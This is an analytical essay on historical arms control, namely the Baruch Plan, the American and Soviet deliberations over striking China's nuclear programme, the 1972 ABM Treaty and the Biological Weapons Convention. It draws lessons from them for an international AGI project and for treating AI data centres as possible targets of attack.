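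### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

Some American officials doubted early on that the monopoly would last. In September 1944, almost a year before Hiroshima, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant told the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years. They wanted to share basic science and set up international inspections, because they thought secrecy could lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the State Department had to decide what to propose to it.

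A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants to draft a plan for the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of its thinking. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

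The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb material. It would also do research, including on explosives. Countries could keep their harmless activities under licence. The consultants thought a ban on the bomb, checked by inspectors, would not be enough. Reactors built for electricity also produce material for bombs, so an inspector at a national plant would have to guess what its owner intended. Under the proposal, inspection would be simpler, because anyone other than the authority who ran a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the plant was for.

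The consultants also planned for the authority's collapse. The authority would spread its plants across several countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, others could do the same. No country would have bombs ready, and a seizure would alert the others. The American delegate later estimated that a country would need up to 12 months to make a bomb in a seized plant, though perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret. The consultants were trying to make cheating too slow and visible to be worthwhile.

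Part of the design depended on the consultants' belief that adding another isotope could "denature" uranium or plutonium, making it much harder to use in bombs but no less useful in reactors. Countries could then run their own power stations at less risk. The consultants admitted that a country could remove the added isotope with great effort, and that new discoveries might weaken the safeguard. Other scientists soon objected that denaturing was impractical, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that they were right.

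### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of the plan. He announced the result on 14 June 1946, in a speech that appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

Baruch's main addition was a demand for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, and he wanted no great power to be able to veto it in the UN Security Council. The consultants had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate penalties, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch also left more of the mining and refining to private industry, according to Zaidi and Dafoe.

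Much of the debate that followed was about the veto, although the veto probably mattered little. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, all saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. Abolishing the veto would not have made a war against the Soviet Union any less destructive. But Baruch had told Americans that the point was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

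### Who would disarm first

Under the American plan, the authority would first survey and take control of the world's uranium and thorium, then move on to production plants and finally to explosives. The United States would release its secrets as each stage required. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by a year. The committee left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch said the country would stop, and dispose of its existing bombs, only once the whole system of control and punishment was working.

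*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, reassured American readers in its chapter on the transition that this order was safe, because the United States would still be in a favourable position with regard to atomic weapons if the effort collapsed at any point. This American advantage was the Soviet Union's problem with the plan.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order on 19 June by proposing a treaty that would ban the bomb and require countries to destroy their stocks within three months. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report in the National Library of New Zealand, they would have six months to pass laws against violations. Each state would punish violators within its own borders, and the veto would stay. The Dutch delegate replied with a list of failed weapons bans, going back to a ban on poisoning wells, according to *Soviet's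 Proposal* in Papers Past.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | International survey of uranium and thorium | Ban on the bomb and destruction of existing stocks |
| American bombs | Given up once controls work | Destroyed within three months |
| If the deal collapsed after the first step | The US has its bombs and knows more about Soviet resources | The US has no bombs and does not know what the Soviet Union is building |

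Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union held only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States, he said, was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have walked away after the survey having given up very little.

States can sometimes overcome this kind of commitment problem by exchanging many concessions, each too small to be worth cheating over. That was hard in 1946. The United States had only about seven bombs that January, so even a few were a large part of its arsenal. But it kept the plants and skills to rebuild any bombs it destroyed, while the Soviet Union could not take back the location of a mine once the Americans knew it.

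### The vote

In the autumn the Soviet Union moved towards accepting inspection, according to the historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center publication which draws on Stalin's papers. In October the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed. But Molotov had just denounced the Baruch Plan at the UN as a way of preserving the American monopoly.

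Baruch insisted on a vote. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for US Atomic Control Approved* (1946) reported that the UN commission accepted his plan in principle on 20 December by 10 votes to 0. Poland abstained, and Gromyko had withdrawn from the discussion. Ten days later the commission adopted its full report by the same margin, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union had a veto there, so it went no further.

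The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Between 1947 and 1959, the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 to more than 10,000.

### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes to make the plan fail. They doubt that better-informed or better-organised negotiations would have saved it.

Stalin's own bomb programme may have been enough by itself to make the plan fail. He had made it a crash effort in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either. Gromyko was speaking forty years later, but the documents from 1946 are consistent with his account. Skobel'tsyn complained that the Soviet position looked bad. Holloway warns against taking Stalin's close interest in the talks as a sign that he wanted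 an agreement.

Soviet fear of inspection was also reasonable. American planners knew so little about the Soviet Union that they had great trouble choosing targets, and inspectors would have located the mines and factories that an attacker needed to bomb. Several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, long associated with pacifism, called for the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence.

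Under the power-shift model in the first section, the United States should at least have been seriously tempted to attack while it had a nuclear monopoly. It did not attack, partly because a war would have been very damaging. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, it had sent most of its army home, and Soviet forces could probably have overrun much of Europe. American leaders also thought they had plenty of time before the Soviet Union built a bomb. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and one war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

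This confidence made war less likely, but it also made a deal harder to reach. Suppose the monopoly benefits the United States by 1 unit a year and harms the Soviet Union by the same amount, and avoiding the arms race that would follow is worth r to each side. If the Americans expect ten more years of monopoly, they will want concessions worth at least 10 − r for giving it up. If the Soviets expect to have a bomb in four years, they will offer at most 4 + r. The two can agree only if r is at least 3. If both had expected four years, any r above zero would have left room for a deal.

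In 1946, r was probably small. Zaidi and Dafoe report that most American policymakers looked no more than about a decade ahead, and that Stalin does not seem to have feared either the bomb or the race. A lead is easiest to trade away when the leader expects it to be short and the follower expects it to be long, but American officials and Stalin believed roughly the opposite.

Many historians doubt that either government made its offer sincerely. The consultants believed in their plan, but by mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Truman administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet Union also wanted propaganda, along with information about the American programme. The historian Shane Maddock suspects that Baruch designed his version as a propaganda ploy.

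Bad faith and disagreement over the order of steps partly overlap as explanations, because a government that sees no safe way to disarm has little reason to negotiate seriously. But if neither side much wanted an agreement, we cannot learn from the 1946 negotiations whether two governments that did want one could have found an acceptable order. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required very different circumstances, such as rough equality in both nuclear and conventional arms, which would have let the two sides make matching concessions.

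### An international AGI project

Some current proposals for AGI closely resemble the Atomic Development Authority. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. A looser version, often compared to the European physics laboratory CERN, would pool money and researchers without banning other projects. It would be easier to agree on because no country would have to give up its own project, but for the same reason it might not end a race.

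*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, blames the Baruch Plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. This explanation fits Gromyko's insistence that states punish their own violators, but it leaves out the order of the plan's steps, which would have been a problem even for governments that did not care about sovereignty.

A country leading in AI would have to offer its rival something early on that the rival could keep if the deal collapsed. The consultants expected the United States to share its knowledge gradually while the country's safety came to depend on physical plants, because a government cannot take back a secret once it has told it. For AI, this suggests starting with computing centres rather than trained models, which a rival could copy in full and run at once. The project might place some centres on the rival's territory, as the consultants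 wanted to do with reactors, so each side would have something to seize if the other cheated. But a seized computing centre might be useful much sooner than a seized reactor, so there would be less warning.

The length of a lead is also a poor guide to how much a state would want in return for giving it up. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years and brought less influence than many had expected. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, turned to cooperation in late 1945 after finding that the bomb did not help him in talks with the Soviets. A lead of a few months in AI could be far more valuable if it allowed one state to go through an intelligence explosion first. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can reliably retaliate, but they see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. A leading state that believes this may refuse to trade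 away even a short lead.

Fear of losing control, by contrast, makes an agreement to stop more attractive. A government that doubts it can control what it is about to build gives up less by stopping, and has a reason to want its rival to stop too. In the calculation above, r would be larger for both sides. This effect depends largely on whether leaders believe in the danger before any harm occurs. In 1946 leaders had already seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, but Zaidi and Dafoe expect many people to find the risk of AI accidents subtle or far-fetched.

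*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post by Signore Galilei, suggests that a powerful monopoly under a single authority may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement of the kind that followed the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. The world has survived with several nuclear powers, but partial enforcement would offer little protection from AI if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.

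Private companies make all of this harder. In 1946 the American government controlled the bomb programme and could offer to transfer it. Private companies develop most AI, so a government would first have to buy them out, take them over or pass laws to restrain them, probably against strong opposition. Its rival would also have to believe that the government could make those companies obey. Baruch's offer already depended on what he called "our constitutional processes", and an offer that also depended on several rich companies cooperating would be harder to trust.

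The atomic authority would have displaced very little existing business because nuclear power was still an idea, whereas AI is already in use across the economy. An authority limited to the most powerful systems could leave most of the industry alone, but it would need a technical boundary between safe and dangerous AI that engineers could not later get around. The consultants of 1946 hoped denaturing would help them draw such a line, but they expected governments would have to keep reconsidering it.

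## American and Soviet plans to attack China's nuclear programme, 1961-1969

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its atomic monopoly, which ended in 1949. In the early 1960s it faced the same choice over China, a far weaker rival, and this time President John F. Kennedy asked for plans. He considered sabotage, commando raids and air strikes, and tried to bring the Soviet Union into a joint effort. His successor, Lyndon Johnson, decided against an attack in September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test. In 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities.

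McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, later dismissed the American discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". But *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that officials did draw up attack plans and that Bundy himself led much of the effort.

### What American intelligence could see

Mao Zedong authorised the programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. The Soviet Union helped until 1959, but it never delivered the sample bomb it had promised. American estimates of China's progress varied widely. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) reproduces a February 1961 memo in which the Air Force expected a test as early as that year. The CIA expected one in 1963.

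A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which comes from a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. The existing nuclear powers had all started with plutonium, so American analysts assumed China would too and looked for a reactor. In March 1963 a U-2 spy plane flown from Taiwan photographed a uranium-processing complex at Baotou. The analysts mistook it for a plutonium plant, apparently because it resembled a French one.

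The analysts also misjudged the enrichment plant at Lanzhou. American officials thought the building had room for about 1,800 compressor stages, when weapons-grade uranium required 4,000. In fact Lanzhou was only months from producing enough uranium for a bomb. The July 1963 intelligence estimate in the State Department's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* did recognise that the programme China began in the late 1950s was more ambitious than analysts had thought likely.

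In August 1964, satellite photographs showed a tower at Lop Nur, in China's western desert. Analysts concluded that the site could be ready for a test within two months, but that China would not have enough plutonium until 1965. On 15 October, CIA scientists wrote that a test could come at any time but might be six to eight months away. China tested the next day, and the debris that American aircraft collected from the explosion turned out to contain enriched uranium.

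### Kennedy's approach to Moscow

In January 1963 Bundy told CIA director John McCone that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of negotiating a nuclear test ban with the Soviet Union was to halt or delay the Chinese programme.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, then studied how to force China to accept such a ban. Their April 1963 report considered propaganda, sabotage, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional bombing and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon, as well as inducements such as trade and food aid. In the covering memo, General Curtis LeMay called open force unrealistic because China might retaliate, and might break any agreement it signed under pressure. However, the chiefs thought that if the Soviet Union cooperated, air strikes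 might bring quick compliance instead of a wider war.

Kennedy's officials therefore looked for a way to get that cooperation. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes a June 1963 meeting where William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, raised an "accidental drop", presumably a bombing raid that nobody would admit to. Foster later recalled Kennedy wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could do it. Kennedy was also prepared to give up a planned NATO nuclear force, which Moscow hated because it would have given West Germany a role. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

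On 15 July Kennedy instructed Averell Harriman, his envoy at the test ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would take action to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether "action" meant bombing. Khrushchev would not discuss action of any kind. He said that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained, and that countries without the bomb shouted the loudest.

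Hughes (1963) told Rusk in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition of a Nuclear-Weapons Capability* that the Soviet leadership clearly opposed a Chinese bomb. Harriman's telegrams, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, suggest that Khrushchev hoped to use the test ban to isolate China diplomatically. But he was competing with Mao for the leadership of world communism, and even a rumour that he was planning with the Americans to attack a communist country would have hurt him.

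### Commandos, bombers and a lunch in September

After Khrushchev's refusal, the Pentagon began to plan a conventional air attack without him. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, Taiwan's security chief and the son of its president, offered commandos if the United States would provide transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach somewhere as distant as Baotou without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of Cuban exiles in 1961, but the two governments agreed to study the idea.

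The Joint Chiefs finished their air plan in December. It required so many sorties that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites instead. Kennedy was dead by then. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote the most thorough review of the options and was sceptical of all of them.

On 15 September 1964 Rusk, Bundy, McCone and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, met for lunch and agreed that it would be better to let China test than to attack unprovoked and alone. They did not rule out attacking if the United States and China were already fighting, or approaching Moscow again. The president approved this the same day. Ten days later Bundy raised the subject with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, who had refused to discuss it in May 1963. Dobrynin refused again, and now seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted.

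### Moscow asks in 1969

In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river. That August, Boris Davydov, a diplomat at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations.

Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow intended to attack. It may have been sounding out the Americans, or hoping that word would reach Beijing and frighten Mao into talks. According to Henry Kissinger's memoirs, President Richard Nixon had concluded that letting the Soviet Union smash China would be against American interests. In September the Soviet premier met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport, and border negotiations began in October.

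### Why neither attacked

A better forecast of China's nuclear test would probably not have led to an American attack, so poor intelligence may not explain American restraint. In his record of the September lunch, in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume XXX, China*, McCone wrote that Rusk did not much care when the test would come. Rusk considered it inevitable and could think of nothing he would do differently if he knew the date. McCone had told him three days earlier that a test was imminent.

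American ignorance of the targets was a more serious problem. Robert Johnson warned that the United States might not have found all the important plants, and he described the one at Lanzhou as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable", although it had already begun to enrich uranium. A commando raid on Baotou alone would have left Lanzhou, the main source of China's bomb material, running.

Even a strike on the right places would only have delayed China's programme. Robert Johnson put the delay at perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground behind stronger air defences. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official who argued for attacking at a planning lunch two days after Rusk's, expected a delay of two to five years and thought that worthwhile. Johnson replied that the United States would find it very hard to repeat the attack two or three times.

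President Lyndon Johnson worried greatly that a strike would lead to a wider war. China could not hit American cities, but it could attack Taiwan or American bases in Asia, and it might mistake a large raid for the start of an invasion. Johnson was trying to keep China out of the war in Vietnam, and he was weeks away from the 1964 election, in which he was campaigning as the candidate of peace. Soviet leaders faced a greater danger in 1969 because China had by then tested a hydrogen bomb and a nuclear-armed missile.

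Neither superpower could find a partner for an attack, partly because each had reason to want China to trouble the other. Some of the State Department's experts on the Soviet Union had argued against working with Moscow at all, because a small Chinese arsenal might help deter the Soviets without threatening the United States. Nixon later reasoned in a similar way.

By the autumn of 1964, many officials also thought that a Chinese bomb would change less than Kennedy had feared. Robert Johnson pointed out that China would be within range of American nuclear weapons for years before it could retaliate with its own, so it would have good reason to be careful. According to the National Security Archive, the State Department's study of October 1963 described the bomb's military value to China as deterring attacks on Chinese territory. Walt Rostow, the department's head of planning, said that the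 Soviet Union had become more cautious after getting the bomb.

Much of the expected damage from a Chinese test was political, and the United States had less drastic ways to limit it than an attack. Rostow's predecessor had suggested helping India to test a bomb before China did, but Rusk vetoed the idea because he did not want to spread nuclear weapons. He preferred a publicity campaign that stressed American strength and hinted that China was behind schedule. In September 1964 the American government announced that China might soon test a bomb, so that the test would surprise fewer people.

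Rowen thought these officials were looking only a few years ahead. He accepted that China would not suddenly become aggressive, but the first Soviet nuclear test had taken place only 15 years earlier, and in another 15 China might have crude missiles that could reach the United States. To see why the time horizon matters, suppose China's arsenal causes 1 unit of harm in the first year, 2 in the second and so on. A strike causes 15 units of harm itself. It has a 50% chance of hitting every important plant, which would delay the harm from the arsenal by three years, and otherwise it achieves nothing. On average, the strike would prevent 6 units of harm over the first five years, which is less than it causes, but 21 units over the first 15 years.

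| How far ahead officials look | Harm a successful strike avoids | Expected benefit | Result at a cost of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12 | 6 | Not worth it |
| 15 years | 42 | 21 | Worth it |

The delay is worth more over 15 years because the harm it prevents would come from a much larger arsenal. Both men could therefore agree on how long a strike would delay China's programme and still disagree about whether to attack.

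In 1980, close to Rowen's forecast, China tested a missile that could reach the United States. But by then Washington and Beijing were cooperating against the Soviet Union, and the missile mattered much less than he had feared. Robert Johnson thought the best argument for a strike was that nuclear weapons would otherwise spread to other countries. India tested a device in 1974, although Japan never built one.

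The two-period example in the first section suggests that the United States had little reason to attack in 1964, because the shift in power looked slow and fairly small and an attack risked war with China in Asia. In *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe find that when one side already has a new weapon, war is more likely if the shift in power from its spread would be large, likely and lasting. American officials had little doubt that China would get the bomb and keep it, and they mainly disagreed about how large the shift would be.

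### Strikes that did happen

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007, each in a single raid. Iraq was already at war with Iran and could do little to retaliate. Syria denied that it had lost a reactor, and Israel did not officially acknowledge its raid there for more than a decade, which made it easier for both to avoid a war. In 1964 Rowen thought Beijing might also prefer to keep quiet about a secret attack.

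The effect of the Osirak raid remains in dispute. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that it turned Iraq's hesitant nuclear weapons effort into a determined, secret one. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War interrupted its work ten years later.

Iran was a harder target. In June 2025 Israel bombed its nuclear sites and killed several of its scientists, and the United States then struck the most heavily protected plants. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar. But attacking Iran had become less dangerous because Israel had already weakened its air defences and its ally Hezbollah. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes delayed Iran's programme by one to two years, at the low end of what Rowen had hoped for in China.

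*Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, treats arming as a choice that depends on how a rival would respond. A state has little reason to start a weapons programme that its rival can see and destroy with little loss. If an attack would do the rival more harm than the shift in power the weapons would cause, the state can arm safely. War is most likely when the rival would fight to prevent that shift but cannot tell whether the state is arming. The rival may then attack a state that has no programme. The paper applies this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. China in 1964 seems to fit the case in which an attack would do the rival more harm than the shift in power.

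In a 2016 model, Bas and Coe also assume that a state does not know how far its rival's nuclear programme has advanced. The state does best to wait while the bomb seems distant, and considers war or a deal only when it thinks the bomb is near. A rival that is closer to the bomb than the state believes may therefore build it without interference.

A target does not need nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery. Attacks on nuclear sites are even rarer when the state already has the bomb. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1991, but it was already under attack by an American-led coalition and wanted to draw Israel into the war. However, there are few cases, and governments tend to strike where they expect no serious retaliation, so the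 record is weak evidence of what a desperate government would do.

### Data centres as targets

A large AI data centre is at least as easy to see from space as the plant at Lanzhou. Its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines show roughly how much computing it can do, but not what the computers are working on or how capable the resulting system is. In 1964 American analysts watched the preparations at Lop Nur without knowing what the bomb was made of. They found out from debris within days of the test, whereas an AI developer could make a breakthrough without any event that outsiders could detect. This is close to the situation that Debs and Monteiro consider most dangerous, in which a government fears a large shift in power but cannot tell whether it is happening.

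The effect of a strike would also be harder to predict. A developer can copy a trained model to another site in advance, which was not possible with an enrichment plant. A delay of a few months would have been almost worthless against China in 1964, but it could seem decisive to a government that believed it was in a close AI race. Bas and Coe find that before either side has a new weapon, war is more likely if one side is expected to get it first and both fear a war once that side has it.

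The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so if either attacked the other's data centres, it would risk much worse retaliation than China could have managed in 1964. This gives both governments a strong reason for restraint, as long as they trust their deterrents. Robert Johnson could argue for tolerating China's bomb because he expected the United States to keep its nuclear superiority. An official could not make the same argument if they believed that a rival's AI would soon make their country's nuclear weapons useless.

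## The ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow, agreeing to leave themselves almost undefended against each other's missiles. A month earlier, both had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, and its most serious violation was visible from space. The Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme soon after signing the convention, and other countries had no reliable way to find out.

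### The limits

An anti-ballistic missile system tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires interceptors to destroy them. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* let the United States and the Soviet Union each build one around its capital and another around a field of long-range missiles. Each site could have at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. A country's two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, so that they could not grow into a regional defence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) notes that a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, but shut the system down in 1976 after a few months of full operation.

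The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which produced the treaty, also produced a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive weapons.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for long-range missiles on land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Missile launchers on submarines, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |
| Bombers | No limit | No limit |
| Warheads on each missile | No limit | No limit |

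The United States accepted lower ceilings partly because it had more bombers and was well ahead in fitting one missile with several warheads that could hit separate targets.

### Why both accepted vulnerability

In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Kosygin was indignant, because he did not see how a weapon that saved lives could be the problem.

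To illustrate McNamara's reasoning, suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and expects 100 to survive a surprise attack, which is enough to deter one. Its rival then builds a nationwide defence that can stop 95 warheads, so only five would get through. To get 100 through again, the country needs 195 to survive, which requires 1,950 warheads if the same share survives as before. It therefore has a reason to build 950 more. The defence is also most useful to a state that strikes first, because it then has to stop only the warheads that survive its attack.

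Neither government had a good alternative. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, attributes mutual vulnerability far more to the physical difficulty of missile defence than to any American enthusiasm for being vulnerable. President Nixon's missile defence programme had survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969, so he was offering to limit something Congress might soon have cancelled.

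Scholars disagree about how much the two sides cared about stability. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that the Nixon administration combined the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union in the ABM Treaty. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the search for strategic stability cannot explain the talks by itself, because both superpowers also wanted to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics, fearing that such challenges could lead to war between them. If either historian is right, the two governments could sign the same treaty without sharing McNamara's theory.

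### Checking by satellite

The ABM Treaty provided for no inspectors. Each side would watch the other with its own satellites and other intelligence equipment, which diplomats called "national technical means". Each also promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately conceal anything from it.

This worked because the negotiators mostly limited things that a satellite could see. They counted launchers, which stay in one place, instead of missiles, which a country could hide. They banned mobile, sea-based, air-based and space-based defences. They also set detailed limits on radars, which are huge and take years to build. A country that wanted to break out of the treaty and defend its whole territory would have needed many new radars, so its rival would have had years of warning.

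Satellites also explain much of the timing. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, compare SALT I with a similar American proposal from 1964 to freeze both sides' missile forces. They argue that the later talks succeeded where the earlier ones had failed because satellite surveillance had improved in between.

SALT I's biggest gap was that it did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, partly because satellites could photograph a silo but not count the warheads inside. In 1970, the United States proposed banning multiple warheads, but only with on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. Many American officials were relieved, because they did not want to give up their lead. Both countries then added thousands of warheads without exceeding the limits on launchers.

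### Disputes and the American withdrawal

The two governments took their complaints to a Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private and could not impose penalties. In the 1970s the United States objected that the Soviet Union seemed to be testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, and the activity stopped. The Soviet Union objected to shelters the United States had put over missile silos during construction, and the United States eventually changed them. An official American commentary published with the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* reports that every Soviet activity the United States questioned either ended or turned out to have an acceptable explanation.

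The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty in the 1980s by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. American satellites found it under construction in 1983. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, but this one was hundreds of kilometres inland and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking satellites. In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and the Soviet Union dismantled the radar.

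The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that the United States is usually slow to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The Krasnoyarsk dispute partly supports this, since the United States stayed in the treaty throughout. However, it publicly accused the Soviet Union well before the Soviets admitted the violation. Waiting probably did the United States little harm, because a single radar could not have given the Soviet Union a national missile defence.

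The ABM Treaty ended through open withdrawal, not secret cheating. Either country could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, and the United States left on 13 June 2002. Bush wanted a national defence against small attacks from countries such as North Korea. The United States later installed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. The treaty had allowed more than that at one site, but it had banned any defence of the whole country, however small.

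Verification could not have prevented the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. By 2001 Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, and the United States no longer thought it needed the bargain. Russia's reaction was mild at first, but in 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to the withdrawal. Missile defences improved by AI could give Russia and China further reason to build such weapons.

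### A ban without inspectors

Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers thought that a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones, and they did not want to encourage poorer states to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, banned biological weapons for all its parties.

The convention prohibits germs and toxins in types or quantities that no peaceful purpose would justify. Whether a laboratory is legal may therefore depend on what its owner intends. A tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and scientists need dangerous germs to develop protection against them. The convention did not set up an inspectorate or require declarations that others could check. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the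 Soviet Union had a veto.

In the early 1970s the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines but also secretly developed biological weapons. The wider programme, which included military laboratories, eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that some leading American scientists found plausible.

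Western governments understood the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. In 1994, researchers showed that most of the victims in Sverdlovsk had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

Several Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the United States was cheating too. No one has shown that it was, but the convention gave the Soviet Union no good way to check. In the late 1990s the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheaters and would expose the secrets of its biological defence programme and its companies.

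### Why arms control is rare

The American objection to the protocol is an example of what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency-security trade-off. They ask, much as Fearon does about war, why two rivals do not save the expense of arming by agreeing on the balance of power they expect to reach. The usual answer is that each fears the other will cheat, but a state can easily prove that it is not cheating by letting its rival look wherever it wants. Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely do this because an inspector who can find hidden weapons can also find weaknesses.

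Their model reduces to a simple calculation. Suppose a state values keeping a deal at 1, being caught cheating at 0 and acquiring the banned weapon at 4. A year of secret work reduces the value of any outcome by 0.1 and has a 20% chance of producing the weapon. If the work fails, the other side has a probability d of noticing the attempt. Cheating is then worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (1 − d) − 0.1, or 1.5 − 0.8d. The state will keep the deal only if this is no more than 1, so d has to be at least 62.5%. If the weapon is easier to make, so that a year's work has a 25% chance of success, d has to be at least about 87%.

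Suppose that inspections could raise d to any level, but that above 75% the inspectors would learn so much about the state's defences that its rival would rather attack than keep the deal. The two sides could still agree to ban the first weapon, with d anywhere from 62.5% to 75%, but they could not agree to ban the second.

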